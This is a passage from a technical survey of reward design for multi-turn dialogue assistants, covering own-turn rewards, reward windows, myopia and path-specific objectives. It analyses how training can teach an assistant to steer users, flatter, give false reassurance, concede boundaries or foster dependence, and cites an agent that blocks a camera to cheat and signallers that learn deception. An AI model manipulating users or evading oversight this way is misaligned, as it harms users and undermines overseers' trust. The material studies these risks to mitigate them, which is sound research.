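Two projects from 2026 train assistants for emotional conversations, in which the reward tracks the user's condition. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, have a judge model place a simulated user at a point in three dimensions, one for each kind of empathy the user needs. At the origin, all needs are met. After each reply, the judge's scores move the point, and the reward is the reduction in distance:

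$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$$

A reward based on the distance itself would mostly reflect earlier turns, so a poor reply late in a successful conversation would score higher than a good reply to someone still very upset. Rewarding the reduction in distance isolates the change after the latest reply. This reward still depends on the judge, because the user's position is a running total of the judge's assessments of the replies, not something the simulated user reports.

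Suppose the distance starts at 5, rises to 5.5 after a difficult question and falls to 3 after the next reply. The question earns −0.5 and the next reply +2.5. An own-turn reward discourages the question. If the question's return also includes the next reply's reward, discounted by the researchers' factor of 0.95, it is $-0.5 + 0.95 \times 2.5 = 1.875$, so training may reinforce the question. At $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate distance cancels out and the return is $5 - 3 = 2$. Training then rewards the assistant for the user's final state, regardless of the route.

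MICA trains each reply on a mixture of the two signals:

$$A_t = \alpha\,\frac{G_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The first term compares the return with the returns at the same turn in other conversations from the same opening. The second compares the immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all turns in those conversations. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, which leaves half the weight on the return and therefore keeps the incentive to prepare the user for later turns.

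Zhang and colleagues also trained models on each part alone, so this is one of the few dialogue experiments with something close to an own-turn reward. The scores below come from EMPA, which tests emotional support with a simulated user.

| Training signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| Total for the conversation, given to every turn | 33.7 | 28.2 |
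| Immediate reward only | 38.5 | 50.8 |
| Return only | 36.1 | 54.5 |
| Mixture | 41.5 | 58.2 |

Immediate rewards alone produced most of the improvement, and with one of the two models they did better than returns alone. They scored 3.0 and 7.4 points lower than the mixture. These results are encouraging for own-turn rewards, but the comparison is confounded because the two signals also use different turns as the baseline. Emotional support may also suit immediate rewards unusually well, since the judge can often recognise a comforting reply at once.

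In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. As the return gained weight, the average test conversation grew from about 26.9 to 32.3 turns, with increases in both failed and successful cases. The researchers regard this as a move towards sustained support, but it could also mean that the assistant learned to keep people talking for longer than they needed. Neither the length nor the score can rule that out.

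Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, take the turn reward from the user simulator itself. After each reply, the simulator updates two numbers from 0 to 100. One is the strength of the user's negative emotion, $e_t$, and the other is the state of the relationship, $q_t$, which covers trust and willingness to engage. The turn reward gives equal weight to improvements in each:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e_{t-1} - e_t}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q_t - q_{t-1}}{100}$$

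Training adds this to a score for the final user state. For each conversation, the program calculates an outcome advantage $A^{\text{out}}$, which measures how well the conversation ended compared with others in the same scenario. It then adjusts each turn by the difference between its reward and the conversation's average turn reward:

$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + 15\,(p_t - \bar p)$$

Suppose three replies earn turn rewards of 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04, and $A^{\text{out}}$ is 1. The average turn reward is 0.04, so the adjustments are +0.9, −0.9 and 0, and the replies receive 1.9, 0.1 and 1.0. The second reply made the user feel worse, but training still slightly reinforces it because the conversation ended well. The adjustments always add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without removing the reward for the final user state.

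Qwen3-8B, a small model, learned far more with this design than from the final score alone. It rose from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale where 0 means the user ends where they began and 100 means they reach the scenario's target. It reached only −4.9 without the turn rewards, and +10.0 when the researchers added them without subtracting the average. The developers wanted the assistant to change the user, so faster learning was a success here. But the same calculation would also help the assistant learn to give false reassurance if the simulated user responded to it. This result is the best support in these experiments for the worry that rewarding each turn makes steering easier to learn, although none of them tested unwanted influence directly.

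Part of what the model learned was specific to its simulator. The trained 8B model scored +16.6 with a simulator from another model family. The losses were larger in scenes of comfort and rapport, perhaps because the two simulators rated warmth differently.

### Whether the user asked for the change

A rater at least judges whether a reply was good, but if the assistant is rewarded for a calmer user, it can earn that reward with anything that calms the user, including sound advice, a distraction or a comforting lie. Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't remove this problem, because the causal diagram would still have an arrow from the reply to the user state and another from the user state to the reward for the same turn. The assistant would have no reason to prepare the user for later turns, but it would still have a control incentive on the user state.

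When someone comes for comfort or teaching, they want the assistant to change how they feel or what they understand, so the reward should take that change into account. How the assistant brings it about still matters, because someone can want comfort without wanting to be deceived.

EIBench shows the distinction because it applies the same turn reward to four kinds of scene. The third column is an interpretation, not part of the benchmark.

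| Scene | Situation | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Something outside the conversation has upset the user | To feel better |
| Repair | The assistant has made a mistake | A correction |
| Defense | The user presses the assistant to give up a boundary | For the assistant to give in |
| Charm | The assistant opens a conversation to build rapport | Nothing in particular yet |

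The reward closely matches the user's likely request only in Support. In Repair, greater trust is welcome if the assistant has earned it by fixing the mistake, but the assistant also gets the turn reward when it wins trust with an excuse. In Charm, the assistant aims for a closer relationship before the user has asked for anything.

In Defense, a good reply may leave the user displeased. Zhu and colleagues therefore set a modest target, in which the user is less frustrated and keeps talking but need not be satisfied with the refusal. The final score stops rising at that target, but the turn reward has no such limit. Neither formula includes a separate term for whether the assistant kept its boundary, so whether giving in earns points depends on how the simulator reacts.

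All 15 existing models tested scored below zero in these scenes with the main simulator. The researchers' training raised Qwen3-8B from −21.4 to +0.2. The model may have learned to refuse more kindly or to concede more, and a separate check on the boundary would show which. People also compared the 15 existing models in pairs, and their ranking correlated with the main simulator's at 0.82. That supports using the simulator to judge ordinary assistants, though not necessarily one trained on its scores.

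### Paying for what the assistant learns

If an own-turn reward undervalues questions, a developer can add a reward for the information they bring in. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) does this with a model that predicts the user's type. In one setting, the type is the exercise strategy that would suit the user best. The assistant gets a bonus when the conversation improves the prediction.

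One version rewards the improvement in accuracy from one turn to the next. Starting at about 10,000 training steps in an education task, the model trained this way learned to ask about the user's type in the first turn, and did this much better than the baseline. In the report example, a bonus of more than 0.3 for what the question reveals would make ASK score higher than ANSWER even if the second rating had no weight, provided that ANSWER earned no bonus.

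The bonus does depend on the user's next message, which the assistant can influence. How much this matters depends on whether the program checks the prediction against the truth. The paper also tests an entropy reward, which measures only how certain the prediction is:

$$r_t = \sum_u p_{t+1}(u)\log p_{t+1}(u) + \log|\mathcal U|$$

Here $p_{t+1}(u)$ is the predicted probability of type $u$ after the turn, and $|\mathcal U|$ is the number of types. With two types, an even split earns 0 and complete certainty earns 0.69. A prediction of 90% for one type earns 0.37, whether or not that type is correct. If the prediction started at 50%, an accuracy reward would give +0.4 for moving to 90% on the right type and −0.4 for doing so on the wrong one.

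The entropy reward can therefore favour making users more predictable over understanding them. A user convinced by STEER now reliably wants a summary, so the bonus could make STEER attractive again even with a discount factor of zero. This conclusion comes from reasoning rather than experiment. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, models trained with each type of reward beat the baseline in pairwise comparisons of how well they personalised conversations, but those comparisons don't measure whether an assistant made its users more predictable.

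Accuracy rewards should be less exposed to this problem during simulated training. The simulation fixes the user's true type at the start, so steering the user away from that type would lower the score. Real people have no such label, so a developer might infer their type from what they later say or choose. An assistant that had shaped those choices would then appear to have predicted them well.

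### What remains when later turns stop counting

Own-turn rewards don't remove the incentive to flatter, as Williams and colleagues showed in their one-turn settings, and can strengthen it. Suppose the assistant in the report example has a fourth option, FLATTER, in which it praises the user's plan and produces an impressive draft that proves useless. The user rates the first reply 0.8 and, after discovering the problem, rates the second turn 0.1. The full return is 0.9, less than ANSWER's 1.0, so training on the whole conversation would favor ANSWER. Training on own-turn rewards would favor FLATTER, by 0.8 to 0.6. With a discount factor, FLATTER has the higher return whenever $\gamma$ is below two thirds. The user's later disappointment was useful evidence about the first reply, but the own-turn rule discards it along with the reward for steering.

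If users can rate an earlier reply after reading later ones, their rating may also reflect the later turns. Training the first reply on that rating can then reward it for what happened in those turns, even though the formula contains only $r_1$. To prevent this, the developer has to record each rating before the assistant's next reply, or use a judge who sees the conversation only up to the reply being rated.

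Such a judge could predict that the question will probably help and give ASK a higher score. This is why Farquhar and colleagues add an overseer's forecast to the turn reward.

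## Limiting how many later turns count: CollabLLM and the reward window

An own-turn reward, the shortest possible window, leaves out some of the credit for clarifying questions. A longer window restores part of it. Comparing windows of different lengths shows what an assistant gains from looking ahead. The best measurements of this in dialogue come from CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues trained to find out what users have left unsaid.

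### How CollabLLM scores a reply

To score a reply, the program lets the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to $w$ more turns, and then scores the whole conversation up to that point. It does this three times and averages the scores. The result is the *multiturn-aware reward*:

$$\mathrm{MR}_w(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\,t_{j+1:j+w}\,\sim\,P(\cdot\,\mid\,t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j+w} \mid g)\right]$$

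Here $m_j$ is the reply at turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including that reply, $P$ is the distribution of possible continuations, and $g$ is the user's goal. With $w = 0$ there is no continuation, so the score covers only the conversation so far.

The conversation-level score $R^*$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(t, y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1] + J(t)$$

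The task score $S$ compares the latest solution in the conversation with a reference $y_g$, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The penalty per 1,000 tokens is 0.1 in document writing and 0.5 in coding and maths. $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant is.

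In one coding example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains a complete function, but it also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not ask for. Another asks which method of splitting the user prefers and how the function should handle errors. A judge that considers only helpfulness prefers the first reply. The task score is zero for both, because the function is wrong and the other reply contains no solution. At $w = 0$, the question scores slightly higher because of the token and interactivity terms. When two or three later turns count, the difference is much larger, because the user's answers lead to a function that passes every test.

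Even a truncated reward can favour a question, but here it does so through the points for efficiency and interactivity, which don't depend on whether the user's answer is useful.

### What the window adds

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with $w = 2$. The table shows the version trained with online direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the current model writes several replies to the same message and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely. The middle column shows the original model instructed to ask questions.

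| Task and measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, overlap with the goal article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents, interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Documents, thousands of tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Code, pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code, interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Code, thousands of tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
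| Maths, accuracy (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths, interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Maths, thousands of tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |

Compared with the prompted model, the trained one improved by an average of 18.5% on the task measures and about 44% on interactivity, which the reward directly includes. The table compares a trained model with two untrained ones, so it does not separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of any training on these tasks.

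An ablation on document writing does separate them. The researchers trained with windows of one, two and three later turns, and with three immediate rewards: a judge's rating of helpfulness, the task score alone, and the full conversation-level score at $w = 0$. The last is the truncated reward, which differs from the windowed rewards only in the length of the window. All three windows beat the immediate rewards on overlap with the goal article, token count and interactivity. Longer windows generally did better, and the researchers chose two later turns as the best balance between the gains and the amount of simulation required.

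This ablation is the most direct evidence that truncating the reward window has a downside in a cooperative dialogue task. But it covers only one task, and the training conversations for documents averaged 4.6 turns, so a three-turn window reaches the end of many of them. We can infer little from the ablation about a three-turn window in a forty-turn conversation.

Wu and colleagues did not measure manipulation, and their training gave the assistant little to gain from it. The simulated user has the goal article in its instructions and asks for whatever is still missing. The task score uses the same article, so an assistant that persuaded this user to accept a summary would still score low. The results show how a window affects helpfulness, but not whether it encourages steering.

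### People, and questions nobody needed

The researchers also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns, with CollabLLM or one of the two untrained models. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users took 10.4% less time than users of the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while CollabLLM's rose. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

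The study shows that skills learned with a simulator can help real users. It can't rule out steering, because the participants rated both the interaction and the finished document, and an assistant that lowered their standards would raise both ratings.

A transfer test shows a drawback of learning to ask questions. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding on Abg-CoQA, a collection that labels each question as ambiguous or clear. The model should ask for clarification if a question is ambiguous and answer it if it is clear.

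| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous (%) | Answers when the question is clear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44 | 95.60 |
| Original Llama | 16.26 | 90.40 |
| CollabLLM | 52.84 | 72.32 |

CollabLLM asked for clarification about three times as often as the original model when it was needed, but it also did so on about 28% of clear requests, up from about 10%. If failing to ask and asking needlessly are equally bad, the trained model does better than the original only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous. For most users, the share may be lower. A longer reward window would not necessarily fix this, since a needless question uses few tokens and may still get a high score for interactivity.

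### Training on whole conversations

CollabLLM's ablation compares short reward windows with no window. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares training on single turns with training on complete conversations. In its main task, a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student without knowing how the student prefers to learn. The models were small, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

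For the single-turn version, a judge model chose between two replies to the same message, based on which it expected to be better for the conversation. For the multi-turn version, it compared two finished conversations, and training used the result to reinforce or discourage every reply. Google's Gemini Ultra preferred the multi-turn model's conversations to the single-turn model's 54.8% of the time at the smaller size and 82.0% at the larger. Models trained with a new algorithm, which compares a model's conversations with each other instead of fitting a reward model, won 72.3% and 95.1% of comparisons with the single-turn model. The first pair of numbers measures the effect of look-ahead more fairly, because both models in that comparison learned from a reward model.

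The researchers attribute the gap partly to how hard it is to judge a reply before the conversation continues. A rater who sees a direct answer next to a clarifying question cannot know which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does with that response. But the gain does not measure teaching, because the judge's instructions list qualities other than whether the student understood the topic, such as clarity, enthusiasm and encouragement to ask questions.

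In another task from Shani and colleagues, the model sells cars and its reward is the sale price. They point out that an opening price can seem too high by itself and still help secure a better sale. A reward for the whole negotiation can teach the model this strategy, which could work by changing what the customer thinks the car is worth. They report no single-turn seller for comparison, so the size of the gain is unknown, but the example shows that the benefits of looking ahead can come from influencing the other person.

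### Histories that another model wrote

Some of the advantage of whole-conversation training may come from reducing a mismatch between training and use, rather than from later rewards. Developers often take the earlier turns from an existing dataset and train only the final reply, but in use the assistant has to continue conversations that it has shaped itself, including its mistakes. This mismatch is a form of *covariate shift*.

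Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, developed a method called REFUEL that avoids the mismatch and also counts the rest of the conversation:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user, and the program picks one of the turns at random.
2. From that turn, the model writes two different replies and continues each conversation to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
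4. Training adjusts the probabilities of the two replies until the difference between them matches the difference in scores.

The last step fits the new model $\pi$ to the relation

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right) \approx R - R'$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $s$ is the conversation before them, $R$ and $R'$ are the final scores, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Because both continuations start from the same point, the average difference in their scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference the reply made. That includes any difference it made by changing the user.

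Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with versions of REBEL, the single-turn method it extends. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4 compare its conversations with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Replies trained | Earlier turns from | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
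| Last only | A dataset | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last only | The model itself | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, scored at the end | A dataset | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, scored at the end (REFUEL) | The model itself | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Training the model on its own histories added about two and a half points on average, and so did training every turn on the final score. At the fifth turn, most of the gain came from the model's own histories, which added 9.4 points when only the last reply was trained. REFUEL gained just 0.8 more. Each figure comes from 500 test conversations, so a gap of a few points at a single turn could be chance.

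The second row is the most relevant to steering because it trains only the final reply, which has no later turn to influence. This training therefore creates no incentive to steer across turns, yet it came within 2.4 points of REFUEL. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of truncation, because REFUEL also trained the earlier replies. A cleaner test would train every reply on the model's own histories with a short window. But the result suggests that a developer who gives up look-ahead can keep a good part of the gain by training on conversations the model has had.

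In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so the assistant could not change them. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and 79.6% on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks. Training only the last reply on the model's own histories gave 80.2% and 73.4%. REFUEL's advantage here cannot come from changing the user. It might come from training more of the replies, or from early replies that improve the assistant's later ones.

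Fixing the user's messages in advance would be a simple way to stop the assistant from steering what the user writes, but it would also prevent the user from answering the assistant's questions. Scoring whole conversations did not help reliably without the right histories. When the earlier turns came from the dataset, the model trained this way won only 34.4% of comparisons on UltraInteract, making it worse than the original model.

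### A cut-off as a safeguard

Wu and colleagues introduced their window to save computation. Farquhar and colleagues use one for safety. In their version, which they call M-step myopia, the agent chooses actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j + r^A_{i+M+1}\right]$$

The terms $r^I_j$ are the rewards at the current step and the next $M$ steps. The final term, $r^A$, is an overseer's estimate of the prospects after that. With $M = 0$, the sum contains only the current reward.

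Discounting gives later rewards progressively less weight, while a window counts nearby rewards heavily and ignores the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply lowers its own rating by 0.2 but raises each of the next 20 ratings by 0.05 by changing the user's expectations. The assistant gains 0.8 over the whole conversation. If the window includes two later turns, with no discounting inside it, the assistant loses 0.1, so training discourages the reply. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no window, the assistant still gains almost 0.2. Removing that gain would require a factor of about 0.8, which would also reduce the benefit a clarifying question brings in the next turn by a fifth. The window counts that benefit in full.

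Farquhar and colleagues tested different horizons in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world with no language and no user. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, so an agent following the intended plan scores once. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

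The researchers computed the agent's best behaviour at each horizon. They also gave it an estimate of future progress, based on a policy that carried out the intended plan, and added varying amounts of noise to that estimate. With an accurate estimate, the agent did the task as intended even when it optimised only the current step. With a noisier one, it needed a longer horizon to succeed. When the horizon was too long, it cheated by blocking the camera. But even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task and too short for it to cheat.

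That middle range probably exists because blocking the camera takes more steps to earn reward than pushing in one box does. A window can separate wanted from unwanted behaviour when the unwanted behaviour takes longer to earn reward.

Even then, limiting the reward window offers no guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that considers only the current step ends with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. A longer horizon can therefore lower total reward as well as raise it. An agent can also stumble on a strategy longer than its window if the first move earns reward within the window. In dialogue, a compliment that also steers the user could be such a move.

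Rewards outside the window can still matter indirectly. With one later turn in the window, the first reply gets credit for the second turn's rating, but the assistant has learned to consider the third turn when writing its second reply. The researchers expect this coupling to be hard to predict, though probably less harmful than optimising the whole sequence directly.

### Questions and steering can pay at the same time

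In the example of the user who wants a report, no window gives ASK the highest reward. ANSWER has the highest reward if the window includes no later turns, and STEER does if it includes one or more. The benefits of ASK and STEER both appear in the second turn, so any window that counts the benefit of the question also counts the benefit of the misleading claim. The action-advice setting of Williams and colleagues has the same timing, since the harmful choice improves the next rating.

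A reward window filters influence by how soon it yields reward, regardless of whether the user wants it. A lesson that makes someone slightly better at judging every later answer could have the same numbers as the 20-turn example above, and a two-turn window would discourage it equally. In Bob's case, influence takes only a little longer to yield reward than in STEER, because the first conspiracy theory yields reward from the second later step onwards.

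The window is more useful if questions help within a turn or two and the worst kinds of influence build up gradually, as emotional dependence or a change in political views might. This timing is plausible, but the experiments with CollabLLM, REFUEL and the teacher model did not measure how long steering takes to increase the reward.

CollabLLM can safely use a reward window because its task score has a fixed reference. If a developer replaced that score with the user's own rating, the same window would reward both ASK and STEER.

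### How later turns can count despite the cut-off

A developer can truncate the reward and still train on later results without meaning to. Many algorithms use a *value model*, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given point. If the program adds this prediction at the end of the window, the training signal becomes

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+w} + V(s_{t+w+1})$$

where $V$ is the prediction. When $V$ is accurate and covers the rest of the conversation, the expected value of this sum is the full return, so the window no longer limits anything. Farquhar and colleagues put an overseer's estimate in the same position. What matters is where the estimate comes from: in one of their language-model tasks, reward hacking returned when they based it on simulated outcomes.

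The labels for a single reply can also include later results. Shani and colleagues tested a version in which the program continued the conversation after each of two replies and the judge compared the endings. Training then treated the comparison as an ordinary judgement of single replies, although a reply could win by changing the student. The resulting model did no better than the ordinary single-turn version, winning 48.5% of comparisons with it, and the multi-turn model beat it 59.2% of the time. One explanation the researchers offer is that its estimates of later results went out of date as the model changed. A developer who used this method could therefore reward steering without getting a better model.

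Later results can also influence which trained model a team releases. Suppose a team trains ten versions of an assistant with own-turn rewards, then releases the one whose users are most satisfied after long conversations. None of the ten learned from later ratings, but selecting this way favours any version that happens to steer its users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this effect in a simple game. In each round, a learner cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

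| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. A learner with a discount factor of zero should therefore defect. Cooperating is a warning sign that the learner is giving up reward now to improve its situation later, as a steering assistant does.

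With ordinary policy-gradient training, learners almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that kept cooperating earned 0 per round and those that kept defecting earned −0.5, so the cooperative ones spread. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner still had a discount factor of zero. More frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

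The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic. Selecting between learners made predictions accurate sooner, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only among those that were right more than 60% of the time.

Population-based training selects much more strongly than a single choice between finished models, because it repeatedly copies the winners' parameters during training. The experiments also used tiny models and no dialogue. They show that truncating the reward does not determine what the whole development process selects for, but not how much steering an ordinary choice of checkpoint would add.

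Krueger and colleagues found another failure that did not require selection. They trained learners by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with a discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. When a learner usually repeats its last action, cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperation then looks better than it is because it gets credit for the effect of the previous round's action.

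Own-turn ratings could mislead in the same way. An assistant that often steers will often be talking to users it has already steered, and their generous ratings may make the latest steering reply look good. Comparing several replies to the same message at the same point in the conversation avoids this error because the user starts in the same state for each reply.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to fix both problems. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner inherits whatever the first one set up. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well in the news simulation. In dialogue, the equivalent would be to have a different model write each turn during training, which would also make it harder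 for an assistant to follow up on its own questions.

Some developers may want to select policies by their long-term results. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) trains a family of policies on plentiful short-term feedback, such as clicks or reactions to single replies. A higher-level policy then learns which member of the family to use for each user from slower feedback, such as weekly returns or subscription renewals. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, short-term data determined 49 and long-term data only the last, which reduced the long-term data needed by about 98%.

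Rastogi and colleagues intend this as a correction for short-term training, which they associate with clickbait and user manipulation. A user who feels cheated may cancel a subscription, so slow feedback can penalise flattery that fast feedback rewards. But a user who has become dependent on an assistant will renew, and the higher level could learn which users respond this way. To keep the protection of a short window, a developer would have to use either the same truncated reward to choose between models, or a test whose standard cannot shift when the user's beliefs change.

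## Scoring against the user as they would have been without the influence

A reward window cannot distinguish ASK from STEER, because both raise the second rating. ASK raises it through what the user tells the assistant, while STEER raises it by lowering the user's standards. A developer could count only ASK's effect by scoring the second turn as a user with unchanged standards would have rated it. This requires an estimate of the *counterfactual user state*, the state the user would have been in had the assistant not exerted that influence.

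### How a path-specific objective works

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide an agent's environment into two parts. The *delicate* state is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate attempts to change it. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Everything else is the *robust* state. The aim is to make sure the agent gains nothing by changing the delicate state, not to keep that state constant.

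For a conversation of two turns, the method has five steps:

1. Draw the causal diagram. The first reply affects the first rating, the user's standards and the user's next message. The standards and the message both affect the second rating.
2. Decide which part of the user state is delicate. Here it is the user's standards for a good report.
3. Remove every arrow that leads into the delicate part from the reply or from anything the reply affects.
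4. Choose a default reply, and work out what the user's standards would have been after it.
5. Continue the conversation from the reply the assistant actually gave, but with the standards from step 4, and add up the ratings.

Apart from a constant that does not affect training, the score for a reply $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the return, $\bar a$ is the default reply, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have developed after that default. The policy $\pi$ generates the later replies, and $\epsilon$ is the set of chance events, which are the same in the real and imagined conversations. Ordinary training would instead use $\mathbf{Z}_a$, the delicate state that the actual reply produces.

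After step 3, no chain of arrows leads from the reply to the user's standards, so the agent has no control incentive on them. The proof covers only what the developer has marked as delicate.

The researchers illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific agent learns from scores calculated as if the person were still on the path. Under those scores the short way earns nothing, so this agent goes the long way and gets 1.

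In another version, the agent took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, which was now clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a corrected score that deducts 11 for pushing, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

An assistant trained this way would behave similarly with a user it had misled by accident, writing the summary that the user now wants. It would have no reason to mislead anyone, but it also wouldn't be rewarded for restoring the user's standards, because changes to those standards in either direction don't affect the score.

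### Two ways to cut the report example

Suppose a developer applies this to the user who wants a report. ANSWER and ASK don't change the user's standards, so their second ratings stay at 0.4 and 0.9. A user who had never accepted that a summary was enough would rate the summary only 0.3 (another invented number).

| First reply | First rating | Second rating, standards held | Return | Second rating, standards and message held | Return |
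|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| ASK | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| STEER | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Holding only the standards at baseline gives ASK the highest return, which neither discounting nor a reward window could do in this example. With a discount factor added, ASK keeps the highest return as long as $\gamma$ is above 0.6.

ASK wins because the user can still answer the question. If the developer also holds the user's message to what it would have been after the default reply, the user never tells the assistant who the readers are, and the second draft is as poor as the one after ANSWER. ASK's return falls to 0.7 and ANSWER wins, as it does under an own-turn reward.

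*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports both kinds of result in two small games. In one, a signaller is strong nine times out of ten, and an opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. A weak signaller gets 1 for retreating rather than defending, and 2 for not being attacked. Ordinary training teaches it to defend so that it appears strong. The researchers then removed the causal link from the signaller's action to the opponent's decision. A weak signaller's action now affected only whether it got the 1 for retreating, so it learned to retreat and stopped deceiving.

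In the other game, the signaller knows a number that its partner has to guess. It usually earns reward when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong guess. Its signal can earn reward only by influencing the partner. When the researchers removed that influence from the reward calculation, no signal was better than any other and the signaller learned nothing.

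Sahbane and colleagues therefore tried *shielding*, which checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But the check goes through every possible situation and assumes the other player's policy is fixed, which would be hard to do for conversation.

Holding only the user's standards at baseline looks like the better design for dialogue, but a single message often contains both new information and the effects of the assistant's influence. A user might write, "It's for the board, so a summary will do." The first half answers a question, while the second may repeat what the assistant has just told them. A simulator would have to keep the first half and replace the second with what the user would have written if the assistant hadn't convinced them.

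### Tests on recommender systems

The largest experiment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* uses the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, in which repeatedly copying the best recommenders made users' interests change faster. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated those interests as delicate. When they chose which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if the interests had followed a baseline. They tried three baselines:

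- the users' interests at the start;
- the interests users would have developed with a recommender that chose topics at random;
- a simple rule under which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three slowed the change in interests by similar amounts, though the random recommender slowed it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, and the calculation added less than 15% to the training time. User loyalty, which the researchers had not marked as delicate, changed as much as before.

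But users' interests still drifted, because seeing a topic increases interest in it and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no reason to change it is unlikely to harm it by accident. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter influences from many directions. Such stability seems less likely for someone who discusses politics mainly with one assistant.

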